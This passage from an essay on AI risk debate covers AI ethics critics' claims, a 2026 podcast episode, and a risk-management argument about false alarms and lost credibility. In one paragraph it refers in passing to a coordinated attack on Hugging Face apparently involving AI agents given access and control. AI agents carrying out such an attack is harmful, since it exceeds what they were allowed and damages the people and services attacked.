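The critics answer that their main claims never depended on weak AI, and better models do not refute the claims they made in 2023. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023) and called the race towards larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". In Scientific American that year, Bender and Hanna listed wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care.

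They have not stopped making claims about capability, however. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a 4 May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked a panel that Sanders had held on the danger of extinction. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected that such talk blames an imaginary machine when "the problem here is people", who build AI, use it and profit from it. She praised the union leaders at another Sanders event for explaining how companies want AI to weaken workers. She also warned that donors from effective altruism were funding election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks. It is fair to ask who funds safety campaigners, and also to note that Bender and Hanna's podcast advertises their book.

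In the same episode, Bender described AI agents as text machines connected to other software, with "random actions" as the result. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was coordinated, so "random" was the wrong word, but Hanna's question about who had given such systems access and control was the right one to ask of OpenAI. Maréchal's claim of an overwhelming scientific consensus against the extinction warnings is hard to reconcile with surveys of AI experts.

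Ethics campaigners may have lost less credibility than their critics suppose. The public shares their distrust of AI companies, and lawmakers still write rules on deepfakes, bias and children's safety. Their credibility on what AI can do has probably suffered more, but no survey has measured this.

### False alarms and false reassurance

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk in public debate, criticises the journal *Nature* for urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It starts from a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Let L be the cost of failing to warn of a real disaster and F the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile if the probability p satisfies

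p > F / (F + L)

For society, false reassurance about extinction is far worse than a false alarm. If missing the disaster is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify a warning.

F is not fixed, though, because every false alarm may make people less likely to act on the next one. Suppose each warning has one chance in ten of being right, and each false one loses a fifth of the remaining audience. On average nine false alarms come before the real one, and after nine the audience has shrunk to

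0.8⁹ ≈ 13%

Nobody has measured how much credibility warnings about AI have lost in this way. The rebuttal to the GPT-5 verdicts uses examples of warnings that proved right, such as those about Covid in late 2019. Someone could equally cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade.

There is only anecdotal evidence about how much a mistake harms the reputation of whoever made it. Hinton became the best-known person warning about AI despite his failed forecast about radiologists. Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall did not stop the Senate from hearing him or The New York Times from publishing his verdict on GPT-5. OpenAI survived the mockery over GPT-2. All of them were prominent enough that editors and legislators kept seeking their views, and a less famous campaigner who made the same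 mistake might not get a second chance.
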